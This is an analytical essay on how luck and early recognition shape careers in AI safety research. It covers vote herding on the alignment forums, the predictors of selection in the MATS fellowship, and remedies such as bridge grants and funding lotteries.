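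The fake upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to add another, and the comments that received it ended with scores 25% higher on average. After a fake downvote, some readers also voted the comment down while others voted it back up, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out, as one of the researchers explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013). Taylor adds that the fake votes attracted more voters, but that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinion of the comment.

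This is herding, in which people follow others' visible judgments instead of forming their own. The site did not sort comments by score, so the upvotes did not move comments higher on the page.

Herding also varied by subject. *Meta*, a LessWrong post about the experiment, quotes the finding that herding was significant for comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but undetectable for economics, IT and general news. Technical posts on AI safety may be more like the comments on IT, and posts on AI policy more like the comments on politics. There may still have been some herding in the categories where none was detected.

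Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran similar experiments on Reddit, which ranks by score. They randomly gave each of 93,019 new posts and 96,486 new comments an upvote, a downvote or no vote. Four days later they recorded the scores, excluding their own votes.

| Experiment | Final score after a random upvote | Final score after a random downvote |
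|---|---|---|
| Comments on the unnamed news site | 25% higher | No clear change |
| Posts on Reddit | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Comments on Reddit | No clear change | 37% lower |

The results for comments are almost the opposite. Ranking might explain the effect of downvotes, because a comment that sinks on Reddit has fewer readers who could correct its score, but it doesn't explain why upvoted comments on Reddit gained nothing. Scores were extremely uneven, so a few very popular comments strongly influenced the averages. When Glenski and Weninger compared the logarithms of the scores, which reduces that influence, upvoted comments did score higher.

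The results for posts are more consistent and matter more for a newcomer's reputation. A random upvote made a post 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), an earlier report of the experiment, found that a random downvote did not reduce the chance of a very high score. It also estimates that only one in 400 of Reddit's daily visitors votes on what they see, so a post's early score reflects the opinions of very few of its readers.

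### Do good posts recover from a bad start?

A 25% gain could stay that size or grow into a much larger gap. To find out which, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same competition among 48 rock songs eight times. This is the experiment whose download records an urn model could imitate.

The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, could listen to the songs and download any they liked. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. Salganik and colleagues used their choices to measure each song's quality, meaning how much people liked it without outside influence. Each of the others joined one of eight separate "worlds" and could see how many earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads.

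Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently, and more unequal still in a second version of the experiment that listed the most popular songs first. Different songs became hits in different worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. If forum posts behave like songs, an outstanding first post will probably find readers, but whether a merely good one does will depend a lot on luck.

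In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that such accidents usually don't last. Suppose that only 15% of people prefer option A to option B, but by chance 95% of the first group choose A. The next group gives equal weight to its own taste and the crowd's, so 55% of them choose A. If the two groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%, and 45% of the third group choose A. A's share keeps falling towards 15%, even though the crowd influences each new group. An inferior option can stay ahead only if its popularity leads new people to choose it at least as often as earlier people did.

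Van de Rijt found signs of this correction in the music data. The table gives the average correlation between downloads and quality across the eight worlds. The last column shows what independent choices would have produced in the second half.

| How the site listed the songs | First half of downloads | Second half of downloads | Independent choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| In random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
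| Most popular first | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The gap had almost closed by the end when the site listed songs in random order, but only about half of it had closed when the site listed popular songs first. Van de Rijt's conclusion that the correction was close to complete therefore applies only to the random order. The forums rank posts by score, so the popular-first result is the better guide to them.

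*Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008) reports a harsher test. Partway through the experiment, the popularity counts were reversed, so that the most popular song appeared at the bottom of the list with the fewest downloads. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the best song recovered in both worlds with reversed counts. Later participants downloaded it 75 times in one world, compared with 74 for the worst song, and 99 times in the other, compared with 58.

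In van de Rijt's own experiment, online workers made seven choices between pairs of pictures, pieces of music or texts. The option that people preferred independently started with a disadvantage but always won in the end. However, participants could still see the less popular option. On a forum, a good post that gets few early votes drops off the front page, and most readers never have the chance to vote it up.

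*The marginal majority effect* (Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with van de Rijt as a coauthor, explains when correction fails. In several experiments, people became noticeably more likely to choose an option once it was just ahead, however small its lead. Suppose 45% of people choose A over B when the two are equally popular. If that share is 35% when A is slightly behind and 55% when A is slightly ahead, a small lucky lead can last, because more than half of new people then choose A. If the share rises only from 42% to 48%, A loses its lead.

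In general, an inferior option can stay ahead permanently if this jump (20 points in the first case) is larger than the gap in appeal between the options (10 points in both). Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalysed three sets of experiments and found that inferior options rarely kept a lasting lead when the jump was smaller than the gap. They note that a website can create such a jump by displaying options in order of popularity, as forums do. The condition applies only loosely to forums, because readers can upvote as many posts as they like, but it suggests that luck matters most between posts of similar quality.

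"Quality" in all these studies mainly means what people would choose on their own. A post that recovers from a bad start has found the readers who like it, but that doesn't prove its research is sound.

### A small forum with unequal votes

Early votes could matter more on the alignment forums than on Reddit because the forums have fewer voters. One strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma adds nine points, or 45%, to a post that would otherwise finish with 20 karma, even if it doesn't influence later voters. The same nine points would make no visible difference to a Reddit post with 2,000. Early events have a similarly large effect in a Pólya urn that starts with only two balls. Raykar (2026) observed that a few early upvotes could easily lift a post to the front page of Lobsters, a small computing forum.

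A small readership also helps authors, because when a forum gets only a few relevant posts a day, a committed reader can look at every title and doesn't need the ranking to find the good ones. Some voters also correct scores they consider too high. In the discussion of *LW Update 2018-07-01* (2018), one user describes voting according to how much karma a comment ought to have. If two comments both deserve about 10 and one has 18, this user might strongly downvote the higher one to bring it back to 10. Voting this way cancels out lucky early votes, but also other people's honest ones.

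These points suggest that early votes have a large effect on how many people read an ordinary post and a smaller effect on an author's long-term reputation. Luck partly averages out over many posts. If it typically moves one post's karma by 50% in either direction, it moves the average of sixteen posts by only about 12.5%, assuming each post's luck is independent. It won't be fully independent, because a popular first post gives the author followers and a heavier vote.

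A newcomer also has to keep writing long enough for luck to average out. Someone whose first post gets three votes may conclude that nobody is interested and stop, much as scientists who narrowly missed a grant were less likely to apply again. None of the vote experiments measured this, because they followed posts and comments instead of their authors.

The forums could measure the effect of early votes themselves. LessWrong tested its recommendation engine by randomly assigning some users to a new version, and those users clicked on 20% to 30% more of the posts they saw. It could run a similar test on early votes by hiding the scores of randomly chosen new posts for a day, then checking how much karma those posts had after a month and whether their authors had posted again.

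### Do heavier votes carry better judgment?

Defenders of unequal votes usually argue that experienced members are better judges. A commenter on *Please don't vote brigade* explains that the EA Forum's designers considered the opinions of trusted contributors more informative than those of average users. Weighting votes may also protect a forum's standards. One user recalls on LessWrong's *Vote strength* page that weighting was partly meant to stop surges of new members from swamping the site. On this view, an early strong vote from a respected researcher gives readers useful information, and they are sensible to follow it.

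The argument has some force, because an expert can recognise a flawed proof that a hundred newcomers would upvote. But if two voters make independent errors, giving one nine times the weight of the other produces the most accurate total only if that voter's errors are typically a third as large, which is a lot to assume.

Baig and colleagues' study of research proposals casts doubt on such a large difference for close decisions, because experienced AI safety researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only slightly more often than chance. Newcomers might agree even less, and published posts probably differ more in quality than those proposals did. The experienced researchers agreed much more often when they were confident. That is a reason to let people express a strong opinion, but it doesn't show that high-karma users' strong opinions deserve extra weight.

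Karma is also a doubtful measure of expertise. One commenter, replying to the comment about the EA Forum's designers, objects that unequal voting treats popularity on one forum as expertise. Because karma is a sum, someone who writes 200 comments that earn five points each has as much karma as someone who writes four posts that earn 250 each. Karma earned on one subject also counts when voting on another, so an author with 10,000 karma from essays about productivity has the same nine-point vote on an interpretability paper as a specialist with the same total.

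*Revisiting the karma system* raises a different problem, which is that the members with the most karma tend to be the most active and committed. They already influence what others think, and weighted votes multiply that influence. If they share a blind spot, giving their votes more weight makes the error worse instead of averaging it out. Louis and Dubova (2026) found a similar danger in the simulations in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*. Simulated scientists who favoured theories that looked successful eliminated bad ones efficiently but failed to find better ones.

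A newcomer with a conventional idea may do well under weighted voting, especially if experienced members can check the idea. Weighted voting is riskier for someone whose work is good but unfamiliar. But equal voting would give more power to the newest members and those with the most friends, and nothing in the vote experiments suggests that it would be immune to herding.

### From karma to a career

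Karma mainly affects whether a mentor or employer ever sees an applicant's posts. Those who see the posts can read them instead of relying on the score. A post can then serve as a work sample, which may be especially useful to someone with no papers or references.

Membership in the Alignment Forum is one professional reward that can come directly from posting. Members can publish there without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to it. The forum had only about 50 to 100 members in 2021. It keeps a separate karma score, according to its *Welcome and FAQ*, so popularity with LessWrong's wider readership doesn't automatically count as standing among specialists.

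A reply to *How does one get invited to the alignment forum* describes three expected ways in. A person could write LessWrong comments good enough for promotion, do alignment work that makes their name familiar to the person replying, or attend an event whose participants the organisers think should be members. The first is open to an unknown writer, but the other two favour people who already have recognition or early access.

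One case shows how contacts can matter even for someone with relevant work. In the discussion of *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a PhD student in machine-learning interpretability describes applying for membership twice in 2020 and hearing nothing. A coauthor who was already a member then contacted a moderator they knew. The moderator suggested posting the work on LessWrong first and having it promoted, but the two used the coauthor's account instead.

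The forum's team replied in the same discussion that the message had gone to someone only loosely involved with the forum, bypassing the normal process for deciding on members. They also said that LessWrong was one of their main sources of new members and invited people to send in papers, posts and comments. The contact got the student an answer but not membership, so the advantage was smaller than it first appears. The forum has also accepted direct submissions from non-members since August 2021.

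If people with high karma turned out to get more fellowships or jobs, the reason could be that good researchers tend to write good posts. Useful criticism in the comments might also have made them better researchers. A forum could test whether karma itself matters by randomly giving early votes to some new authors' first posts and following all the new authors' careers. But a single vote has a small effect and a career depends on many other things, so the forum would probably need thousands of new authors to detect a difference.

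## What predicts selection and performance in an AI safety fellowship?

Besides forum posts, selection committees see an applicant's references, earlier programmes, publications and test results, some of which depend on early access. If these predict both who gets into a fellowship and how well they do there, committees are probably picking up real differences between applicants, but if they predict only who gets in, committees may be rewarding past recognition for its own sake.

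MATS seems to be the only AI safety fellowship with enough public data to answer this question. The data come from an unsigned web report on MATS selection, dated 10 May 2026 and written to help plan the autumn 2026 round. Its selection figures cover 2,203 applicants for summer 2026. Mentors had not yet rated the summer fellows, so its performance figures come from earlier cohorts, and most cover fewer than 100 people. The report contains 31 analyses of anonymised records, so a few striking results will be flukes, and results that recur in several cohorts deserve the most weight.

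### References from inside the field

Applicants to MATS could name up to two referees. According to MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?*, 19.6% of applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation received a ranking from at least one stream, compared with 7.2% of everyone else. The second group includes 412 people with no referee on record, many of whom MATS had rejected before they reached the referee stage. Excluding them makes the comparison fairer and raises the 7.2% to 8.9%. The rate was 11.3% for applicants with a referee from academic machine learning and 4.4% for those with a referee from an industry other than AI.

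MATS compares predictors by their AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that a predictor gives a higher value to a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked than to a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked, counting ties as half. A useless predictor has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1.

| What MATS knew about the applicant | AUC, all applicants | AUC, last stage |
|---|---|---|
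| Application score | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| Agreement with a reference ranking of AI risks | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Coding test | – | 0.61 |
| Years of involvement in AI safety | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Referee from an AI safety organisation | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Number of kinds of AI safety activity | 0.53 | 0.52 |

The last-stage figures and the 0.82 cover only the empirical track. The 0.58 can be calculated from MATS's counts, in which 26% of ranked applicants had a referee from an AI safety organisation, compared with 10% of unranked applicants.

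Having a referee from the field has an AUC of only 0.57, partly because few applicants had one. A yes-or-no predictor can't separate the many applicants who share the same answer. If 15% of applicants at the last stage had such a referee, an AUC of 0.57 would mean that streams ranked about 32% of them and 16% of the rest. Having such a referee may therefore go with twice the chance of being ranked, even with an AUC this low.

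It is less clear why having a referee who has supervised AI safety research predicts selection. Streams read references at the last stage, and a letter from such a referee may contain better evidence than other letters. Applicants with such a referee have also usually done relevant work. Either explanation would be consistent with sorting or with cumulative advantage. The association would be a Matthew effect in the strict sense only if mentors trusted a familiar name more than the evidence justified.

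### Does each earlier programme help?

If people entered AI safety by completing one programme after another, applicants who had done more should have had better chances. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* provides little evidence of this. The number of activities an applicant reported had an AUC of 0.525 among all applicants, barely better than chance. Years of involvement was a somewhat better predictor, but only about half of applicants gave a usable answer.

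This is evidence against the idea that every step brings people closer to the top. It is weaker evidence against the idea that one particular programme helps people get the next opportunity, because the measure only counts the kinds of activity an applicant ticked on a form, such as a course or a research programme. Someone who had spent three months working under a well-known researcher could get the same count as someone who had taken an online course. The form did ask which courses and programmes people had done, but a bug swapped the two follow-up questions, so MATS can't rely on most of the answers.

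A commenter on *Where do AI safety fellows go?* reports that, on average, about 10% of each cohort had done MATS before.

Applicants' views predicted selection better than their activities did. MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ranking. Streams ranked 15.1% of the fifth of applicants whose answers matched most closely, and 3.8% of the fifth whose answers matched least. A close match may show that an applicant has thought carefully about the subject. It may also be easier for people who already know AI safety researchers and have heard which risks they worry about. If so, the question would favor applicants with contacts in the field, even though it doesn't ask about contacts.

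### The coding test and range restriction

For several years, MATS gave applicants a commercial coding test. Its *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores with whether they were admitted, and fellows' scores with the ratings their mentors gave them during the fellowship. It covers the three cohorts before summer 2026.

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with ratings |
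|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Eighth | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Ninth | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

Applicants with higher coding test scores were clearly more likely to get into MATS, but they did no better once there. MATS concludes that it should give the test less weight or drop it. However, only fellows get ratings, and MATS had chosen them partly for their coding. The result could therefore come from range restriction, which weakens a correlation when researchers observe only people already selected on the predictor.

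A commenter on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* uses basketball to explain the problem. Among professional players, height has little to do with pay, yet teams aren't wrong to prefer tall players. The data leaves out most short people because they never reach the league. Nearly everyone who does is tall, and the few short players are there because they are exceptional in some other way.

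The organisers of the Yale fellowship, which introduced students to effective altruism, found no relationship between interview scores and later involvement in four cohorts. In response to concerns about range restriction, they said they had accepted most applicants in two of them, which reduces the problem. But they interviewed only 22 to 40 people per cohort, so for one of those two cohorts the true correlation could have been anywhere from −0.67 to 0.66.

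A rough calculation shows how much the same problem could lower the coding test's correlation with later ratings at MATS. Suppose a programme admits the top tenth of applicants on an overall judgment. Suppose also that this judgment correlates at 0.45 with the coding test, which roughly reproduces the AUCs in the table, and at 0.5 with later ratings, which is a guess. If the test and ratings had a correlation of 0.2 among all applicants, the correlation among fellows would be about 0.02. A correlation of 0.4 would fall to about 0.26.

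The pooled correlation across the three cohorts is about −0.09, with a 95% range from −0.23 to 0.05. The test could therefore be modestly useful for choosing among all applicants, but it is unlikely to strongly predict what mentors value.

The data may also reflect collider bias. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for "mission alignment", or commitment to reducing the risks of AI, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. Good programmers may care less about those risks. But the same pattern would appear if streams accepted applicants who were weak in one quality only when they were unusually strong in the other, even if the two qualities were unrelated among all applicants.

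Dropping the test might do little harm, because the rest of the application contains much of the same information. In MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to the application score raised the AUC at the last stage only from 0.677 to 0.688. This AUC is for predicting who gets ranked, so it doesn't show whether the test helps predict who does good research.

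A strict cutoff on a coding test can also exclude good researchers. In an addendum to *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, Beth Barnes describes nearly having a panic attack during the test for a machine-learning bootcamp and probably scoring below the bootcamp's usual standard. Once there, Barnes was not much slower than people with a reputation for coding well, and by the time of the addendum was leading a project on testing AI models.

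A practical test later in the process can matter more than the application, as seems to have happened in a stream that Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran for summer 2026. The stream set applicants a five-hour engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* found almost no correlation (0.05) between task results and application scores among the 87 people who completed it, though range restriction is severe here too, since all 87 had passed several earlier cuts. The six people who got offers had averaged 31.8 on the task, compared with 22.2 for the 80 who were rejected after it.

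### How well can an application predict a mentor's rating?

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the coding test with education, experience and, for the eighth and ninth cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together, these explained 8% of the variation in mentors' ratings in the seventh cohort, 34% in the eighth and 26% in the ninth. The accompanying summary gives the figure as under 25%, which is too low for the eighth and ninth cohorts.

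The real predictive power is probably lower than these percentages. Each model covers only 55 to 67 fellows, and the model for the seventh cohort seems to use five features while the others use nine. With so few people, even random numbers would appear to explain some of the variation. A standard correction for this reduces the three figures to roughly 0%, 23% and 12%. No feature was a strong predictor in all three cohorts.

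The models leave out everyone MATS rejected, so they don't show that ability hardly matters. They do suggest that reviewers can't tell very well who will do best among the stronger applicants. MATS itself calls fine distinctions among the top fifth of applicants largely guesswork. If so, chance decides many of the closest cases, and some people start their careers with a fellowship that others of equal ability just missed.

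The ratings can also be used to check for favouritism. If streams had admitted weaker people because of well-connected referees, those people should have done worse than the other fellows. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows in the ninth cohort. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation had an average rating of 7.65 out of 10, and the other 54 averaged 7.31. So there is no sign that streams overvalued these referees, though the mentors who gave the ratings had also chosen the fellows.

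Reviewers' scores explained 18.3% of the variation in ratings among 59 of these fellows, and the figure was still 18.3% when MATS also included whether a fellow had a referee in AI safety. One of those scores was for motivation to work on AI safety, which people with a referee in the field have probably already shown.

Fellows with a referee from academic machine learning did slightly worse than the rest, averaging 7.18 against 7.67. In groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. But it would make sense if professors praise nearly all their students, as some employers in the field complain.

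Publications are a less subjective measure of performance than ratings. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that applications predicted, with an AUC of 0.72 to 0.78, which fellows would later publish. Those figures are too optimistic because MATS tested each model on the same fellows used to build it, in some cases as few as 21. In the two most recent cohorts, the best predictor was the reviewers' score for earlier publications. People who have published before may be better researchers, but they may also have coauthors and unfinished papers from earlier work, which would give them a head start whatever their ability.

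### Do mentors' ratings measure ability?

Mentors rate fellows on skill in their own area, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and mission alignment. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 60% to 69% of the variation in these ratings in each of four cohorts, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6 between pairs of ratings. The ratings overlap this much even though they ought to vary separately to some extent, since a brilliant engineer may know little about AI safety.

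MATS attributes this to the halo effect, in which a good overall impression of someone raises every specific judgment about them. The ratings may also be correlated because talented people learn quickly and do well at most things. That would explain the link between skill and knowledge, but it explains less well why mentors think the best researchers also care most about the risks of AI. If the overall impression depends partly on how a fellow talks, or on whether they share the mentor's views, the ratings reflect those things as well as ability.

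A second measure of performance is the score that reviewers give to the research plan each fellow writes during the programme. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between these scores and mentors' ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in three successive cohorts. The plan scores did not predict publications either, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.08. With plan scores and mentors' ratings so weakly correlated, at least one of the two is probably a poor guide to general research ability, although valid measures needn't agree closely, since someone can plan well and work badly.

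The average rating also stayed between about 7.2 and 7.5 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though completed applications rose from 878 for the seventh to 1,296 for the ninth. A larger pool should let a programme choose stronger people, unless the extra applicants are weak. Mentors may instead be judging each fellow against what they have come to expect, in which case ratings could stay flat even if fellows improved.

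All of this limits how well any application could predict ratings. If half of the variation in ratings is noise, a perfect measure of ability would explain only the other half. The weak predictions at MATS may therefore reflect poor ratings as much as poor applications.

### What alumni think they gained

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked its alumni how the fellowship had helped them. Of the 106 people in the analysis, 32 credited improved research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor, and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff.

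MATS concluded that connections and validation dominated and that people named skill less often. Skill ranks first in its own table, but a lead of two people is too small to mean anything. MATS may have reached its conclusion by adding together the résumé, connections and references, which got 75 mentions in total. But one person could apparently give several answers, so those mentions may come from far fewer than 75 people.

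The answers matter because a fellowship offers different kinds of benefits. Skill makes someone a better researcher, while a line on a résumé can impress an employer even if the fellow learned nothing. A mentor's reference is partly both, because it gives an employer accurate information about the fellow, but an equally good researcher without a mentor would have nobody to write it.

In 2024, 72 alumni of the first four MATS programmes answered an earlier MATS survey, a response rate of 46%. When asked how the fellowship had helped them in job applications, more of them again mentioned skills (49%) than "legible career capital" (38%), meaning achievements that an employer can easily recognise. More alumni called their fellow participants a major source of value (82%) than their mentors (72%), and 63% had met a research collaborator. Early access to peers may therefore matter, as well as access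 to a famous mentor.

Alumni know whether they learned something, but they aren't well placed to judge what persuaded an employer, because they rarely see their references or hear why they got the job. MATS got a different picture in late 2025, when it interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It concluded that the dominant signal in hiring was having worked with a candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague, which counted for more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Organisations have too few senior people to supervise a bad hire, so they want evidence from someone whose judgment they know.

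If that is right, a mentor's reference matters more than the 21 mentions suggest. It would also be one of the clearest ways early access leads to a job in AI safety, since newcomers can improve their coding alone but can't get an endorsement from a researcher they have never worked with. The interviews are impressions from people MATS picked, and MATS has an interest in concluding that fellowships are useful to employers. Still, some interviewees said a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who work well only under close supervision.

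### Would the fellows have succeeded anyway?

Alumni surveys can't directly show what fellows would have done without MATS, but the 2024 survey gives some clues. Fellows in summer 2023 received $4,800 a month, and 30% of the alumni said they would have taken part without pay. People that determined might well have found another way into the field. But 78% said that one of their publications would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers, and "possibly" leaves open that the paper would have happened anyway.

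For some people the fellowship mainly saved time. Among alumni, 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. A few described much larger effects. One wrote that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. If a small number of fellows account for most of a programme's effect, the typical fellow's experience is a poor guide to its total value.

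AI Safety Camp, the part-time programme, paid for an outside evaluation. For its *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research looked up 101 participants from three of the camps. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting work from the camp itself. After excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or related fields, Arb Research judged that 8 of the 101 had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

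Arb Research's final estimate is that 5% to 10% of the AI safety camp's participants become AI safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have. The assessment has no comparison group. The estimate could be too high because, as Arb Research acknowledges, people with no research experience who sign up may already be on the way into the field. But the stricter count also leaves out experienced machine-learning researchers who might have stayed in ordinary machine learning without the camp, which could make the estimate too low. In a separate survey with 24 responses, four people called the camp pivotal and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking.

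Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants would be far more informative than a survey, but no AI safety fellowship appears to have published such a comparison. It would also measure the benefit of getting in together with any harm from being turned down. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* cites personal encounters with several people who gave up on AI safety after rejections from MATS and a similar programme. At Yale, the organisers knew of only about three rejected applicants who ever became involved in their group, all of whom had reapplied and completed the fellowship. If rejection drives people away, fellows will look better than rejected applicants even when the fellowship teaches them nothing.

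MATS could compare the 126 applicants who got offers for summer 2026 with the 63 on its waiting list. If half of the 63 were working in the field 18 months later, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 22 percentage points. Pooling three rounds of the same size would reduce that to about 12 or 13 points. Streams rank applicants separately, so there is no single cutoff, and the analysis would have to adjust for how many streams wanted each person and how highly they ranked them. Some people on the waiting list will also have joined another fellowship, which would make MATS look less useful than it was.

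## Can programmes and funders weaken the effect, and at what cost?

A committee that favours applicants with an earlier fellowship may be choosing well. In *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025) set out the case for concentrating public research money on a few scientists. The case is that a small share of scientists produces most of the influential work, past performance predicts later performance, and large groups can afford equipment that small ones can't. In AI safety, the same reasoning would favour giving mentors' limited hours to whoever will use them best.

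A second fellowship isn't necessarily unfair. Engineering students often do two or three internships before their first job, and learn different things from each. Someone might learn to run experiments in one fellowship and to choose problems in the next.

Most of the studies that Gigerenzer and colleagues review find that each extra dollar produces less as grants get larger. If mentoring works the same way, a first fellowship helps a newcomer more than a third helps someone who has already had two. But a mentor who mainly wants a project finished still has good reason to take the experienced applicant.

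The larger harm is that able people may leave after one unlucky decision. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of 130,000 NIH grants in which reviewers' scores identified the best 2% but barely distinguished among grants between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where the funding line usually falls. The sample contains only funded grants, so range restriction may explain part of this result. If near misses drove people out of AI safety as often as they drove scientists out of the NIH system, about eight of the 63 people on MATS's summer 2026 waiting list would leave the field. The number could be lower, because they can apply again within months, or higher, because they have invested less in the field.

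These arguments mostly concern different applicants. A strong record is good evidence about applicants far above the cutoff, but small differences between records are poor evidence for choosing among those near it. Changes that affect only applicants near the cutoff should therefore lower the quality of those selected only slightly.

### Keeping near misses in the field

People who win early apply again more often than people who narrowly lose, so the cheapest remedy is to write better rejection letters. The Canadian Institutes of Health Research (CIHR) sends applicants their reviewers' comments and the band in which they ranked. According to CIHR's *Project Grant Program*, unsuccessful applications between the 75th and 90th percentiles deserved funding, and differences in rank within that band are meaningless. Applicants learn their band about two weeks before the final decision, which gives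 them more time to prepare another application.

Experiments with job applicants suggest that the wording of a rejection matters. In *Closing the Gender Gap in Re-Applications for Senior Roles*, Bohnet, Chai and colleagues randomly varied what an organisation told 1,386 rejected finalists. Information meant to raise their confidence closed the gap between women's and men's rates of reapplying. A gap can also close because fewer men reapply, so this doesn't prove that such letters keep more people applying overall.

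For *Women's Job-Search Persistence*, Bapna, Benson and Funk (2021) ran a similar experiment at a staffing company, where rejected women were less likely than rejected men to apply again. The difference nearly vanished when the company cited poor "fit" instead of "quality", or gave no reason. A standard rejection letter may therefore do less harm than blunt criticism, though the applicant learns nothing from it. A trial at Denmark's Lundbeck Foundation, which Cairo (2025) describes in *Staying in the game*, should provide better evidence on grants. The trial varies what rejected applicants are told, tracks who reapplies, and runs until the end of 2028.

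A fellowship could tell everyone on its waiting list that a stream had ranked them, and let them skip the first stage next time. This would be nearly free and would strengthen the applicant pool, but it wouldn't create places, so each returning applicant who got in would displace someone else. Sending encouraging letters to people who failed the first screen would weaken the pool and could waste months of their time.

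Bridge grants pay applicants who narrowly missed funding while they improve their proposals. CDF, a Canadian dermatology funder, runs a small scheme that offers up to C$100,000 for a year to someone whose CIHR application was good enough to fund but was turned down for lack of money. The researchers who repeated the Dutch grant study at six funders suggest that bridge grants may be one reason early-career applicants rejected by CIHR did comparatively well.

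If small awards weaken the effect, funders can do so with little money. CIHR's *Project Grant* results for autumn 2025 list 421 full grants worth about C$413 million, and 83 smaller awards worth C$9.7 million for highly rated applications on priority topics. In spring 2026, CIHR made only 19 such awards, worth C$1.9 million, which was less than half a percent of what it spent on full grants.

The rules of a bridge scheme can also defeat its purpose. Carleton University's *CIHR Bridge* describes grants for researchers whose latest CIHR application failed, but only if they have previously held a CIHR grant or a national health award from abroad. These grants help established researchers through a bad year but exclude anyone who has never won such an award. In AI safety, two months' support for all 63 people on the MATS waiting list would cost about $600,000 at the monthly rate MATS paid in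 2023. A funder might prefer to spend that money on more fellows.

### Drawing lots at the cutoff

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, and some or all of the rest enter a draw for funding. The best-documented examples come from European research grants.

The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lots only to break ties, as one of its officers explained in an interview for *Using lotteries to allocate research funding* (Trentacosti, 2021). Panels rank proposals as usual, and when they can't separate the ones at the cutoff, the foundation puts numbered slips into capsules and films the draw. In one month of 2021, it used lots to order 9 of 278 proposals, according to *Swiss funder draws lots to make grant decisions* (2021). The foundation's letters say when a draw decided the result, so applicants who lose a draw know their proposals were good enough. Applicants raised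 few objections, but some people worried about the foundation's reputation.

Germany's Volkswagen Foundation relied more heavily on lotteries in a programme for risky ideas, with grants of up to €120,000. From 2017, a jury picked the best 15 to 20 proposals in each round, and the foundation then drew the same number again at random from all the proposals the jury considered fundable. Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that women's share of the grants rose from one in six to one in four, and that 60% of grantees produced publications in both the jury-selected and lottery-selected groups. DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding* (2025) adds that the two groups were also very similar in patents, later funding and career effects.

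This is weaker evidence of equal quality than it appears. The whole programme made 183 grants, some before the lottery began, so each group had fewer than about 90 grants. Comparing groups of that size would often fail to detect a difference of less than 20 percentage points.

The British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has gone furthest. Since 2022 it has awarded its grants of up to £10,000 by lottery among all applicants who pass a quality check. The Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose by about 70%. Researchers of Asian heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of winners. Since both shares rose by six points, most of the change among winners seems to have come from the change in who applied.

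Broader figures suggest that selection changed as well. The academy's chief executive, Hetan Shah, said in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) that non-white researchers had risen from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners.

Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change...*, compared the partially randomised scheme with two of the academy's fellowships and found that the switch attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. The drawback is that more people now write proposals that fail. In its 2025–26 round, the British Academy funded 244 of more than 1,200 applications, a success rate of 19%.

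A lottery doesn't stop the winners from gaining an advantage later, because they still put the grant on their CVs. One Volkswagen grantee told Knoke's readers, in effect, that nobody at his university cared whether a grant had come from a draw. An evaluator of the programme put this down to the foundation's high reputation. A lottery can make the initial award fairer, but a grant from a well-known funder may impress the next committee as much as one awarded without a draw.

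Funders can partly correct this by giving unsuccessful applicants something to show as well. Shah said that British Academy applicants could now tell their universities they had passed the quality test but lost in the draw. A fellowship could do the same by letting people list themselves as finalists.

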